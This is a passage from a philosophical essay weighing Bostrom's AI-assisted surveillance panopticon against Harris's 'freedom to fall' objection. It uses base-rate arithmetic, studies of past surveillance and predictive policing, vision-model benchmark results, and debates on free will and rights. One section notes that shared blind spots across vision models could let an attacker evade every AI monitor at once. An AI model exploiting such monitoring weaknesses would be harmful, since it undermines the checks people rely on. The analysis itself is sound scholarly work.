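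In practice, false alarms would cluster around certain people. A chemistry teacher might set off the alarm every week, while an accountant might never do so. Fewer people would then come under suspicion, but the number of alarms would stay the same. Engineers could teach the software to ignore people with a long history of false alarms, but a plotter with such a history could then escape detection.

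### Checking the alarms

Flagged people in the panopticon go through further review before anyone is imprisoned, which greatly raises the share of suspects who are guilty. Suppose officers review the 8 million innocent people and 7,920 plotters from the first example, clear 99% of the innocent and correctly keep 99% of the plotters. That leaves 80,000 innocent people and about 7,840 plotters, or roughly ten innocent people for every plotter. If inspectors then visit everyone who remains and are equally accurate, 800 innocent people and about 7,760 plotters are left, so about nine in ten of the remaining suspects are guilty.

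But each round also lets some plotters go. By the end the system has missed about 240 of the 8,000, including 80 in the first stage, and in the easy-nukes world that could mean 240 ruined cities. To lose only about one city, the whole chain would have to catch 99.99% of plotters, so each stage would have to dismiss far fewer than one plotter in a hundred. Officers could make such mistakes rarer by clearing people only when they were very sure, but then they would clear fewer innocent people.

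The calculation also assumes that errors at each stage are independent, but an officer who watches the same video as the software may misread it for the same reason. An inspector who opens the cupboard gets new evidence, so a visit is a better check than a second look at the video, though it takes longer and intrudes more.

Keeping the officers who review alarms alert would be harder than finding enough of them. If the software raised 8 million false alarms a day and each took ten minutes to review, about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them all. But if the 8,000 plotters were spread over a year and each set off one alarm, officers would face about 370,000 false alarms for every genuine one. At 48 alarms a shift, a typical officer would see one genuine alarm in about 33 years of work, and would have to recognize it after seeing only false ones.

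Requiring only listed suspects to wear tags, as Bostrom suggests for a partial version, would improve these numbers. If the list contained 80 million people and 90% of the plotters, a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce only about 8,000 innocent suspects, roughly one for each plotter the system caught. But the 800 plotters missing from the list would not wear tags. The authorities would also have to draw up the list from evidence they had before the tags recorded anything.

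### What earlier systems found

Governments have already tried, on a smaller scale, both collecting data on everybody and listing likely suspects. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted Under Section 215* (2014) examines an attempt at the first. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk, under an order that a special court renewed about every ninety days. The board's summary, reproduced in the blog post *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), describes the purpose as identifying communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects. The board, an independent federal agency, concluded unanimously that the programme "has not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots", in the wording of *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), a notice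 by the privacy group EPIC.

The failure is relevant because the panopticon would also have to find unknown plotters. But phone records show little beyond who called whom and when. A man working alone in his kitchen may call nobody, while a camera would record what he was doing. There were probably also few plots to find, and even a well-designed programme may find little when it looks for rare events. The board's finding is therefore good evidence that collecting records on everyone does not by itself reveal plotters, but much weaker evidence about continuous video.

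In 2013 the Chicago police department listed 426 people whom it considered at especially high risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot. The model behind the list used arrest records to count a person's links to homicide victims. Being arrested with someone who later became a victim counted as a direct link, and being arrested with an associate of that victim counted as an indirect one. The department's central operations staff then adjusted the list using other police intelligence and sent it to the district commanders, who decided what to do about the people on it.

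The department would not assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had similar links but were not on the list, and weighted them to resemble the 426 in age, arrest history and other respects. People on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list appeared, but the researchers found a similar fall when they tested false starting dates, including dates before the list existed. They concluded that the fall was part of an earlier trend.

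The police hardly used the list for prevention. More than two-thirds of the 48 commanders' presentations that the researchers observed did not mention it, and commanders received little practical guidance on what to do about the people listed. The pilot is therefore weaker evidence of how well software can predict violence than of what happens when a department receives names without a plan.

The paper also reports that Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list appeared, and that only 16% of the victims had any link to an earlier homicide victim. Since the model used only those links, it could not have identified the other 84%, however well the police had responded. A worldwide list of suspects would have the same weakness if most attackers lacked the sign the authorities were looking for.

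Saunders and colleagues also warn that, because homicide is rare, even a person whom a model rates as "very high risk" might have a risk of only 1% a year. The model would again flag about a hundred people for every correct prediction. They imagine a new method that raises the number of future killers found among 100,000 people from one to six. Its makers could truthfully advertise a 500% improvement, but the police would still have to put all 100,000 people through a prevention programme to reach the six killers.

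Predicting where crime will happen has had somewhat more success than predicting who will commit it. Saunders and colleagues describe a field experiment in which software chose small areas for extra patrols better than crime analysts did, and crime fell, though developers of the software were among the researchers. They report no fall in crime in another experiment, on blocks at high risk of property crime. Such software can learn from thousands of past burglaries, but it would have no past cases for a weapon that nobody has used yet.

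The lack of cases also makes it hard to test the system. Engineers could measure the false positive rate quite accurately by trying the software on millions of ordinary people. But to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of plotters, they would need to test it on about 300 plotters without a miss. To show that it catches at least 99.99%, they would need about 30,000, which is more than Bostrom's estimate of how many exist. They could hire actors to stage attacks, but the actors would test only the kinds of attack the engineers had thought of.

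### How well AI reads images

The AI in the panopticon would have an advantage over these older systems because it could look at what people were doing instead of counting their arrests. Current models are good at this, but their error rates are still well above the level needed to screen eight billion people.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants, and a model passed a set only if it answered each variant correctly on all four tries. By that stricter standard, the top five averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

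These questions are harder for AI than situations in an ordinary kitchen would be, because the researchers chose ones that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People also made mistakes, and a single person answered the original question in each set correctly about 91% of the time. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra made about two mistakes in a hundred, far more than the one in 10,000 that a false positive rate of 0.01% allows.

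Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mostly to misjudging a position, direction or path, or to miscounting objects. Of the failures they examined, 16% involved something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. The wearer's hands would often partly hide objects from a camera worn on the chest.

More reasoning did little to fix this. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score on the strict standard by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3 on visual ones. The operators of a panopticon could not count on more computing alone to make its visual judgments much more reliable.

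Models have had even more trouble with pictures that they must search piece by piece. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models solved 9 of 85 such tasks, while people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have since replaced those six, so the score no longer reflects what AI can do. It still shows that a model can excel at reasoning and coding but do very badly at examining a picture closely.

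A second AI model would be an unreliable check on the first, because different models often fail on the same images. In one set of questions from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they mostly answered the other three correctly. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. The eight did not include the newer GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later. An attacker who found such a blind spot could use it against every station that relied on similar models.

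People make better checkers because they make different mistakes from models. Kelly and colleagues found that models tend to do best on the categories where people do worst, and vice versa. People did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions and best on visual ones, where the models were weakest. This supports Bostrom's decision to put human officers, or a hundred citizens, between the software and the police. But these checkers would see only the clips the software flagged, so they couldn't catch a plotter it missed.

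### What a camera leaves out

People can agree on the correct answer to each question in these tests by looking, but they may not be able to see whether someone is preparing a mass murder. Harris raised a related problem for the God Machine, which is supposed to intervene only against grossly immoral acts. In *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), he argued that whether an act is murder depends on its context, which cannot be learned by examining the agent.

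To see why, imagine a woman who shoots a stranger because she believes he is about to stab a child. She has saved the child's life if he is holding a knife, but killed an innocent man if he is holding a torch. Her beliefs and intentions may be the same in both cases, so a machine that examined only her brain could not tell which had happened. It would also need to know what the man was holding. A defender of the God Machine could reply that it reads every mind, including the man's, and could work out the facts from all of them. But the defender would then be conceding Harris's point about reading the agent alone, and the method fails when nobody present knows the relevant fact.

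The panopticon's cameras would show the knife or the torch, and because everyone present would wear a tag, it would also have several views of the scene and recordings of the weeks before. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could watch what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Video would therefore supply much of the context that a brain scan lacks, but it would not directly show what anyone intends. Harris cites a 2004 BBC report of a woman who performed a caesarean on herself. Software that classified her hand movements and the objects near her would have registered a woman cutting into her own abdomen with a blade, but it would have needed to understand much more to recognize that she was trying to deliver a baby.

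The missing context would rarely matter at the moment of a catastrophic attack. People sometimes kill in self-defence, but it is very hard to imagine what would justify releasing a plague. Harris's argument therefore has less force against a system that stops only civilizational catastrophes than against one that tries to stop every murder.

It regains much of its force once the system has to act earlier, during preparation, and it is hard to decide which preparations should count. A researcher who grows a virus to make a vaccine may use the same flasks and hand movements as one who means to release it. They differ in what they plan to do next. The cameras might record the attacker's plan if the attacker typed it or told a friend, but a careful attacker working alone would do neither. An officer could ask about the flasks through the tag, and both researchers would say they were working on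 a vaccine.

How much this limits the panopticon depends on the weapon. If a bomb required an arrangement of glass, metal and a battery that had no other use, software could search for that arrangement without information about anyone's motives, and false alarms might be rare. If the weapon could be made through ordinary laboratory work, many of the people flagged would be scientists trying to protect the world from it.

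## What is the freedom to fall supposed to protect?

Harris uses "freedom to fall" for several different things, and a machine could threaten one of them without threatening the others. At least five arguments share the name, and they concern praise and virtue, moral learning, whether people's decisions have any effect, a person's standing among equals, and a right to do some wrongs. Some of these arguments count against the God Machine but hardly at all against the panopticon.

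### Choosing wrongly and acting wrongly

In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, the bioethicist Jonathan Pugh distinguishes the freedom to choose to do wrong from the freedom to actually do it. He finds both in Harris, who sometimes worries about measures that make immoral acts impossible and sometimes celebrates "the exhilaration and joy of choosing".

To illustrate the difference, Pugh uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a violent young man, undergoes the "Ludovico technique", a brutal aversion therapy. Afterwards, whenever he begins to form a violent intention, he feels too sick to carry it out. The prison chaplain thinks the treatment has taken away Alex's ability to choose. Pugh thinks the chaplain is mistaken, because Alex can still decide to hit someone and the nausea stops him only after he has decided. Pugh compares this restriction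 on what Alex can do with a "revised Ludovico technique", which would restrict what he can choose by altering his emotions so that he never decided to hit anyone.

The God Machine resembles the revised technique because it makes people change their minds. The panopticon is closer to the original, except that the obstacle is a police officer rather than nausea. An officer is less disturbing because he can ask for an explanation and may accept it, while Alex would feel sick even if he were defending himself.

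Diéguez and Véliz (2017), in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, read Harris as concerned only with free will, because a drug for improving people's morals would put no external obstacle in anyone's way. On that reading, his objection would barely apply to the panopticon, which works entirely through external obstacles. Pugh's broader reading fits Harris's words better, since Harris insists that action matters as well as choice.

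The two freedoms are also hard to separate. Pugh cites Aristotle's point that people choose among things they believe are in their power. If everyone knew that the police would stop any attempt to release a plague, some people who might have considered it never would, so the panopticon would influence their choices as well as their actions. But beliefs about what is possible shape everybody's choices. A person who knows that a bank vault is locked does not plan to walk in and take the money, and nobody thinks this makes her will less free.

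### Praise and virtue

The most familiar version of the objection is that people deserve praise for doing right only if they could have done wrong. The God Machine makes murder impossible, so nobody living under it would deserve praise for not murdering.

This has little force against the panopticon. A scientist who is tempted to release a virus but decides that it would be monstrous has resisted a real temptation, even if the police would have stopped her. If she held back only because she was wearing a tag, she would deserve no praise, but the same is already true of someone who refrains from murder only for fear of prison.

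Even when aimed at the God Machine, the argument faces a reply based on a thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. As Diéguez and Véliz retell it, Black wants Jones to shoot Smith and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into doing it if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black never interferes. Jones seems fully responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Persson and Savulescu adapt the case by imagining a "freaky mechanism" in someone's brain that would force her to make the right decision if she were about to make a wrong one. She decides rightly for her own reasons, so the mechanism does nothing. They conclude that she deserves as much praise as anyone else, because responsibility depends on what actually led to her decision. Harris answers in *How Narrow the Strait!* that the issue is liberty, not praiseworthiness.

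That answer is a partial concession, since Harris had earlier written that virtue disappears along with the freedom to fall. He also says in the same reply that he is talking about moral responsibility, which is hard to separate from praise and blame. He is right that philosophers still dispute what Frankfurt's case shows. But if it works, people who never come close to murder would keep all the credit they have now, and the God Machine would affect only the responsibility of those whose minds it changed.

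Another difficulty is that good people often cannot bring themselves to do terrible things. Diéguez and Véliz argue that someone whose character makes cruelty almost unthinkable is no less free than a person who finds it tempting. They point out that, for Aristotle, a truly virtuous person does the right thing without inner conflict. Harris could reply that a virtuous person's own character restrains her, whereas a machine would intervene from outside.

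His later papers do move in that direction. Diéguez and Véliz quote him conceding that some forms of biological moral enhancement would leave room for freedom. In these papers he objects to changing people's attitudes in ways that bypass their reasoning. The God Machine does this, because it replaces a person's decision without giving them any reason to change it. The panopticon doesn't bypass reasoning, because the officer's questions and warnings give the wearer reasons to stop, and an arrest restrains him without changing his attitudes.

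### Options that nobody uses

If the issue is liberty, Harris needs to explain what law-abiding people lose when a machine takes away an option they would never have used. He and his opponents argue about this using John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room to talk to someone, unaware that the door is locked.

Persson and Savulescu say that the man stays freely, because he thinks and decides exactly as he would if the door were open. They add a variation in which he doesn't know whether the door is locked and doesn't check, because he wants to stay anyway. They argue that it would be peculiar if whether he stayed freely depended on a fact he had freely chosen not to find out. Harris relies on Locke's own verdict that the man stays voluntarily but "is not at liberty not to stay". Both sides can be right, since the man is responsible for staying even though he is unable to leave.

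The remaining question is whether that inability matters if he never discovers it. Harris (2016) argues in *Moral Blindness* that it does, and gives several cases. In one, the authorities have secretly cancelled your passport. You are proud of it and reassured by it, but you never try to travel, so you never learn that it is invalid. In another, seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and the God Machine swaps the drugs for sugar pills. The patients die without ever trying to take them. Harris also imagines that the machine erases his ability to speak Italian while he sleeps. He thinks it absurd to say that these people suffer no harm unless they try to use what they have lost.

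Deception is only part of the harm, which arises because the traveller and the patients take comfort in something that is no longer there. If the government announced that it had cancelled your passport, you would no longer be deceived, but you would still have lost the freedom to travel. Harris is right that an option can be valuable to someone who never uses it.

Harris's cases are convincing partly because each involves something the person was entitled to have. Suppose instead that a man keeps poison in a cupboard in case he ever decides to kill his wife, and someone secretly replaces it with sugar. He never opens the cupboard again. He has lost an option, just as the patients did, and he may have found the poison just as reassuring. He might complain that somebody had searched his house, but he could hardly complain that he had lost the means to murder his wife. The cases therefore show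 that losing an unused option can be a harm, but not that it always is, so they leave open whether the option of committing a terrible crime is worth having.

In *Enharrisment*, his opponents Persson and Savulescu (2016) accept the more modest conclusion that the God Machine would undermine freedom, but they think other values, such as well-being, might still justify it.

The cases also differ in what people lose. Cancelling a passport or swapping a pill takes away an external means of acting, as the panopticon would if the police confiscated a plotter's equipment. Erasing someone's knowledge of Italian takes away part of the person, and the God Machine does something similar when it removes a decision or a memory. Anyone who finds the Italian case the most disturbing has a reason to think the God Machine is worse than the panopticon, even if both prevented the same murders.

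### Learning from one's own wrongs

Another argument is that people become better partly by doing wrong and seeing the results, which they couldn't do if a machine prevented the wrongdoing. Harris makes this objection to the God Machine, which he says would have stopped anyone from learning from moral mistakes.

Persson and Savulescu reply that he exaggerates, because people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as stealing or cheating on their taxes. They also think some lessons are not worth the harm done in learning them. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who in Dostoevsky's novel tells his brother about a couple who abused their small daughter. Ivan has heard that people could not know good and evil unless such things happened, and he asks why anyone should know them "when it costs so much". As his question shows, the argument about learning leaves out the victim, who suffers for the wrongdoer's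 lesson.

The God Machine would damage moral learning more than the panopticon would. It can make people forget what they planned, so a man who had nearly committed murder would have nothing to reflect on. If an officer stopped him under the panopticon, he would know what he had tried to do and would have to answer for it. People do learn from failed attempts, and a man caught with a knife outside his enemy's house may be horrified at himself even though he killed no one.

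How much people would lose under the panopticon depends on how many wrongs it stopped. If it stopped every petty theft, few teenagers would ever steal something, feel ashamed and decide to give it back. If it stopped only acts that would destroy civilization, people would lose much less, because hardly anyone would be left to learn from such an act.

### Decisions that take effect

Another argument is that the freedom to fall protects agency. An agent must be able to act, so an agent's decisions must be able to change what happens. If a machine guarantees that nobody will be murdered, a person's decision not to murder does not affect whether a murder takes place. In that respect, the person is no longer an agent. Harris writes in *How Narrow the Strait!* that without agency in this sense, making decisions is "both morally and practically barren".

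Pugh thinks this idea can make Harris's scattered remarks consistent, if we read them with Aristotle in mind. Aristotle held that a good human life consists in acting virtuously, not merely in having a virtuous character. He also distinguished praise, which suits a good character, from honour, which suits a flourishing life. Harris could therefore say that he is not concerned with praise and still hold that virtue needs the freedom to fall. People might keep their good characters under the God Machine, but they would lose the chance to act on them. Pugh offers this as the most consistent version of Harris's view, but does not claim that Harris would accept every detail.

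The argument applies at least as clearly to the panopticon as to the God Machine, because the panopticon lets people decide and then blocks the decision's effect. If sound, it would be a serious objection, but it has several weaknesses.

One weakness is that people can be responsible for what they do even if the result would have happened anyway. A swimmer who pulls a drowning child out of the water has saved the child, even if a lifeguard was about to jump in. Pugh describes a similar position, that it is enough for a person to control whether she or the machine is the author of the act. Another weakness is that a flourishing life, as Aristotle understood it, depends on things such as friends and wealth, which other people's crimes can take away. Stopping those crimes could therefore protect more good lives than it damaged.

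Prison is another problem for the argument. It takes away a person's freedom to commit many crimes, and Harris notes that people usually consider it the opposite of freedom. Most prisoners are there partly as punishment, but Pugh points out that preventive detention schemes hold people after they have served their sentences, solely because they seem likely to offend again. A critic of moral enhancement could say that altering someone's choices is worse than imprisoning them. Harris cannot easily say this, because he insists that a choice has little value unless it can take effect.

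Pugh concludes that objections of this kind face a dilemma. The freedom at stake must be valuable enough to outweigh the prevention of serious harm, but the more valuable it is, the harder it is to explain why widely accepted measures such as prison do not also violate it. Harris could reply that a prisoner has had a trial and can appeal, while nobody can appeal against the God Machine's decisions. That is sensible, but it shifts the question from whether people can do wrong to who has power over them.

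### The standing of an equal

Harris also argues about power. In *How Narrow the Strait!* he borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between two ideas of liberty, from *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Liberty as licence is the extent to which a person can do whatever he might want to do, without social or legal constraint. Liberty as independence is a person's status as an independent equal rather than a subordinate.

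Every law reduces liberty as licence, whether it forbids murder or criticism of the government, but only some laws reduce liberty as independence. Dworkin thought that a law against violence insults nobody, because it protects interests that everyone shares. A law does insult a man if it restrains him because officials think he is unfit to decide how to live, even if it forbids very little.

The argument from independence is that free people must be answerable to one another as equals. If a machine controls them and is accountable to no one, they are its subordinates and therefore not free, no matter how few acts it prevents.

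This helps to explain why Harris accepts laws against murder but not a machine that prevents it. People accused of breaking a law can defend themselves in court, and voters can replace the politicians who wrote it. Harris objects to making wrongdoing impossible by a method that lacks this accountability. In a passage that Persson and Savulescu quote, he asks how anyone could have the God Machine's operations "regulated, challenged, or even reviewed".

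He even compares accepting the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu call this an exaggeration, because the machine restricts freedom only a little. They compare it to a social contract, whose laws limit what citizens can do without making them slaves. If liberty means licence, they are right, since most people would hardly notice the loss. But their reply does not answer an objection about independence. A slave whose owner forbids only murder has nearly as many options as a free citizen but is still a slave. Philip Pettit's theory of domination develops this thought.

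Persson and Savulescu offer a better reply in suggesting that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine and decide borderline cases. They then weaken it by putting some acts permanently on a black list and others permanently on a white list. If members of the assembly were about to move one of these acts to the other list, the machine would interfere to stop them. Persson and Savulescu defend this by citing Germany in 1933 as evidence that democracies can make terrible mistakes. The worry is reasonable, and many constitutions put some rights beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. But a court that strikes down a law has to explain why, and the legislators remain free to think it was wrong. The machine could instead change the members' minds, so the assembly could not properly supervise it.

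The panopticon has an advantage here, because its officers are human and its arrests are visible. A wearer could challenge an arrest in court, and a parliament could debate the rules without anyone altering its members' thoughts, though the people running the system might not allow such challenges. The argument from independence therefore counts against anyone who prevents acts without being answerable for it, whether those acts are grave wrongs or as harmless as planting tulips. It does not automatically count against preventing grave wrongs.

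### A right to do some wrongs

The last argument is that people sometimes have a right to do wrong, and that a machine which stopped them would violate that right. Jeremy Waldron defended such rights in his 1981 paper "A Right to Do Wrong". The idea is consistent if a right to do something is a claim that others should not interfere. A man who spends all his money on himself may be acting badly, but it may still be wrong for anyone to take the money and give it to charity.

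A Pomona College outline of Waldron's paper separates the weaker claim that a right to do wrong is possible from the stronger claim that such rights must exist, given what rights are for. In *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of a book by Mark Osiel, Muñoz summarizes Waldron's reason for the stronger claim. Rights would not truly protect autonomy if they covered only harmless choices, such as between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. They must also cover choices people can get badly wrong, such as how to vote.

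Critics deny that autonomy needs this much protection. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) argues that people can develop their characters by choosing among permissible acts, because some permissible acts are morally better than others. For example, whether someone helps a stranger for an hour or a month shows a good deal about her character, although neither option is wrong. *Defending the right to do wrong* (2012) sides with Waldron and finds that none of the objections makes the idea of such a right incoherent, but concedes that some of them may show such rights to be weaker or less common than their defenders thought.

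*Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, records another objection, from a student. A person making racist remarks may have a right not to be bludgeoned for it, but other people are free to drown him out. Perhaps, then, he has no right to make the remarks, only a right against certain ways of stopping him. If so, how a machine intervenes matters a great deal. A would-be poisoner has no right to poison anyone, but he might still have a right not to have his thoughts rewritten, which the God Machine would violate and a police officer who took away the poison would not.

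Defenders of a right to do wrong need not extend it to murder. Persson and Savulescu say that a right to autonomy does not include a right to commit atrocities, and Waldron's argument about voting or spending money does not require one. His argument is a stronger objection to the panopticon as Bostrom describes it, because that system could suppress anything a very large majority strongly disapproves of. In some places that would include leaving a religion or joining a hated political party. A right to do wrong is most useful to people who do such things, because it protects them even if their neighbours are correct that they are acting badly.

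## Does stopping only catastrophes answer the objection?

Most of these arguments concern wrongs far smaller than the destruction of civilization, so a catastrophe-only limit might escape them. Someone who thinks that the limit meets Harris's objection could argue as follows:

1. The limit takes away only a tiny part of the range of wrongs that people can commit.
2. What remains is enough for virtue, for moral learning and for people to direct their own lives.
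3. Nobody has a right to commit the acts that the limit takes away.
4. If people keep that much room and lose nothing they had a right to, they lose no freedom of any moral weight.
5. Stopping only catastrophes therefore costs people no freedom of any moral weight.

The argument is only about interception. Even if it succeeds, it does not show that watching everyone is acceptable, because the cameras would record billions of people whom no officer would ever need to stop.

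The claim about range is easy to defend because nobody has yet deliberately done harm on the scale of Bostrom's threshold. People could still commit every kind of wrong they have committed so far, including murder, torture and most of the great crimes of the twentieth century.

History also supports the claim that people would keep enough freedom to do wrong. A villain in the fourteenth century could burn down a village but could not end civilization, and nobody thinks this made him less of a moral agent than people today. If people had enough freedom for virtue and vice before anyone invented the black ball, they would still have enough if the police stopped everyone from using it. A critic could reply that an officer would be restraining the modern villain, whereas the medieval one only lacked the means. That difference matters to the argument about standing as an equal, but it does not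 affect how much room a life has for virtue or learning.

### How each version of the objection fares

The argument from praise loses nearly all its force if only catastrophes are prevented. Hardly anyone is praised today for not killing a billion people, so hardly anyone would lose praise. The exception is someone who comes close to doing it. Suppose a man has grown a deadly germ and plans to release it in the morning, but would have changed his mind overnight and destroyed it. The God Machine would have altered his decision weeks earlier, and under the panopticon the police might have arrived that evening. Either way, he loses the chance to stop himself. That is a real loss, but few people would risk a billion lives to preserve that chance.

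The arguments from moral learning and from a right to do wrong fail against a system that stops only catastrophes. People could still learn from every wrong they learn from now, and Waldron's defence of such a right does not require it to cover mass killing.

Stopping only catastrophes greatly weakens the argument that decisions must take effect. People could still betray a friend, rescue a stranger or kill a rival, with all the usual results. Only the decision to bring down civilization would have no effect. A critic might say that this is the most important decision anyone could face, so losing the freedom to carry it out matters more than its rarity suggests. The critic is right only if a freedom becomes more valuable when more is at stake.

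Limiting the system to catastrophes does not answer the argument from equal standing, which concerns the operators' power over other people rather than the number of acts they prevent. Sparrow argues that even a machine that intervenes only when people choose to act immorally may make them unfree, since somebody holds power over them the rest of the time. People who can switch the system on against a plague might also be able to switch it on against a strike, and a written limit protects citizens only if somebody can enforce it against the operators. The claim that people would lose nothing of moral weight therefore holds for their freedom to do wrong, but not for their freedom from other people's power.

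### Persson and Savulescu's wider limit

Persson and Savulescu defended a limited machine in their 2016 reply to Harris's book *How to be Good*. Their points about learning and autonomy apply even more strongly to a machine that stops only catastrophes. They thought reading Ivan Karamazov's protest might have made Harris less ready to call the machine "a million times worse than Milton's God", who permits the torture of children for the sake of freedom.

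Persson and Savulescu accept that the restriction may involve some loss, but argue that any good in the freedom to commit an atrocity is "vanishingly small" next to the harm to the victims. They had made the same argument in 2012, writing that if the machine did cause a loss, the absence of victims would outweigh it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the passage.

A rule that stops only catastrophes is much narrower than Persson and Savulescu's, because it leaves ordinary murder to the police and the courts. If Persson and Savulescu are right that their machine leaves enough room for moral life, the narrower rule must leave more than enough.

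The narrower rule also fits their original worry better. Harris points out that they began with the need to save the world from even one maniac who might do limitless harm. That fear is a reason to stop the maniac, but not every murderer. To justify the wider machine, they turned to the suffering of individual victims, which is no less when there is only one victim.

### If a billion deaths, why not one?

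The argument for preventing only catastrophes would work almost as well for preventing murder too. Murder is a small part of the wrongs people can commit. Most people live full moral lives without seriously considering it, and nobody has a right to commit it. Persson and Savulescu accept this conclusion, but anyone who wants to stop at catastrophes needs a reason to reject it.

Murderers kill roughly 400,000 people a year worldwide, about 1/3,000 of Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. Preventing every murder would therefore save as many lives, on average, as removing a 1 in 3,000 annual chance of a catastrophe that size. If the annual chance were lower, a system that stopped murders would save more lives than one that stopped only catastrophes.

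The rule is also hard to justify to the victim. Suppose a man is about to strangle his wife while both are wearing tags. The software detects the attack but can't alert anyone, because only one person will die. Knowing that the rule preserves her husband's freedom to do wrong would not comfort her.

### Why God might let people try and fail

Philosophers of religion have argued about the same problem more closely than anyone in the surveillance debate. According to the argument from evil, an all-powerful, all-knowing and good God would not allow people to do evil. The usual answer, the free-will defence, is that God allows it because the freedom to do evil is worth more than the resulting harm. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, notes that this defence and the objection to moral enhancement rest on a similar thought. The line Harris takes from Milton is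 part of God's explanation of why he left people able to sin.

In 1978 the philosopher Steven Boër argued that the free-will defence is irrelevant because God could have allowed free will without the harm. *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?* (1982) describes his proposal. God would let people choose freely and try to carry out their choices, but would prevent the evil they intended through "coincidence miracles", such as a gun jamming or a poisoner picking up the wrong bottle. Boër thought that free will requires only the ability to choose and to try. If he is right, interception leaves free will intact however many deaths it prevents.

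David Lewis, an atheist who wished the free-will defence some success, explores what is wrong with this idea in *Evil for freedom's sake?* (1993). He asks why God did not put Stalin in a playpen, where he could do all the evil he liked without harming anyone. Stalin need not have known. His choices would have been just as free and just as wicked, but millions of people would have been safe.

Lewis answers that Stalin's freedom would then have mattered much less. If freedom is to be worth the evil that comes with it, it must include choices that matter, not just choices like which breakfast cereal to eat. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga had defined significant freedom as freedom to do something that is right or wrong. Lewis found this too weak, because composing a silent speech against God could count as wrong, and God could leave thoughts like that free while controlling everything people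 did. He therefore added that significance also depends on how much good or harm the choice can cause.

This is close to Harris's view that a choice is worthless unless it can take effect. Lewis illustrates what this view implies by imagining God's answer to a prisoner who prays for release from the Gulag. God refuses, because if he stood ready to rescue Stalin's victims, their fate would not really be in Stalin's hands, and Stalin's freedom would be less significant. Lewis was unsure whether this answer is monstrous, but he was inclined to think it was not.

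If a freedom's significance grew with the stakes, the power to end civilization would be the most significant freedom, and the catastrophe-only limit would take away the freedom that most deserved protection. The theologian and philosopher Richard Swinburne similarly thinks that "very serious free will" must include the ability to do dreadful things, as Ekstrom (2021) explains in *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom*. He adds that victims benefit too, because it is good to be of use, even as the means by which others have their freedom. Ekstrom finds this abhorrent when applied to people who suffer torture or slavery.

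Even those who accept Swinburne's view need not extend it to civilizational catastrophe. Stalin had no means of destroying civilization in the 1930s, but he had enough power over other people to make his freedom as serious as anyone could want. Lewis also points out that a choice can be momentous without including an evil option. In his example, a splendid painting has slowly become covered with dirt and is now splendid in a different way. Cleaning it would destroy one fine thing to recover another, so the choice matters a great deal, but neither option is evil. In *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*, Cohen (2025) argues against the free-will defence on the assumption that "morally innocent freedom" is valuable too. If so, the worst options add even less to the value of freedom than Swinburne supposes.

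### Why people rescue victims without hesitation

Lewis then asks why we should not do as God does and leave victims to their fate, so that evildoers' freedom keeps its significance. He answers that rescuers also have significant freedom, and how they use it matters. A second answer, which he credits to the philosopher John Bishop, is that God's protection would be complete, while people who do their fallible best leave the evildoer in "a very imperfect playpen", where his choices still matter.

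Both answers work well for someone like Schuringa, who chose to risk his life to stop a bomber and could easily have failed. They work less well for the panopticon. An officer who sends a drone in response to a software alarm is doing a job, and a system that stops 99.99% of attempts is a nearly perfect playpen. The better the system works, the closer its operators come to God's position in Lewis's story. Harris therefore has some reason to treat near-certain interception differently from ordinary rescue. If the system stopped only catastrophes, though, interception would be nearly certain for only that kind of act, and potential murderers would remain in the same imperfect playpen as today.

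Lewis thought his two answers succeeded but left a puzzle. He did not know why people who rescue a victim give no weight at all to the attacker's freedom to kill, instead of deciding that the victim's life outweighs it.

Even if the freedom to murder has some small value, as Persson and Savulescu allow, one life is surely enough to outweigh it. So whether or not that freedom has value, it gives the officers no reason to let the husband strangle his wife. Any good reason for preventing only catastrophes must come from what it would take to stop murders as well.

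Lewis also considers a subtler strategy, which resembles the God Machine. If God knows in advance what each person would do if left free, he can leave people free only when they will choose well. One objection is that this freedom would be bogus. If God would have taken away my freedom whenever I was going to do evil, it seems I could never really have done evil. Lewis replies at length but concludes that we do not know whether his reply works. The God Machine faces the same doubt, since it leaves a decision about murder alone only if the person is deciding against it. The panopticon does not, because its officers react to what a person has begun to do, so he is really free to begin.

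Augustine, whom Lewis quotes through Plantinga, thought that a creature that sins freely is better than one that cannot sin, just as a runaway horse is better than a stone. Lewis replies that we should think of the people the horse tramples.

### Sterba's just state

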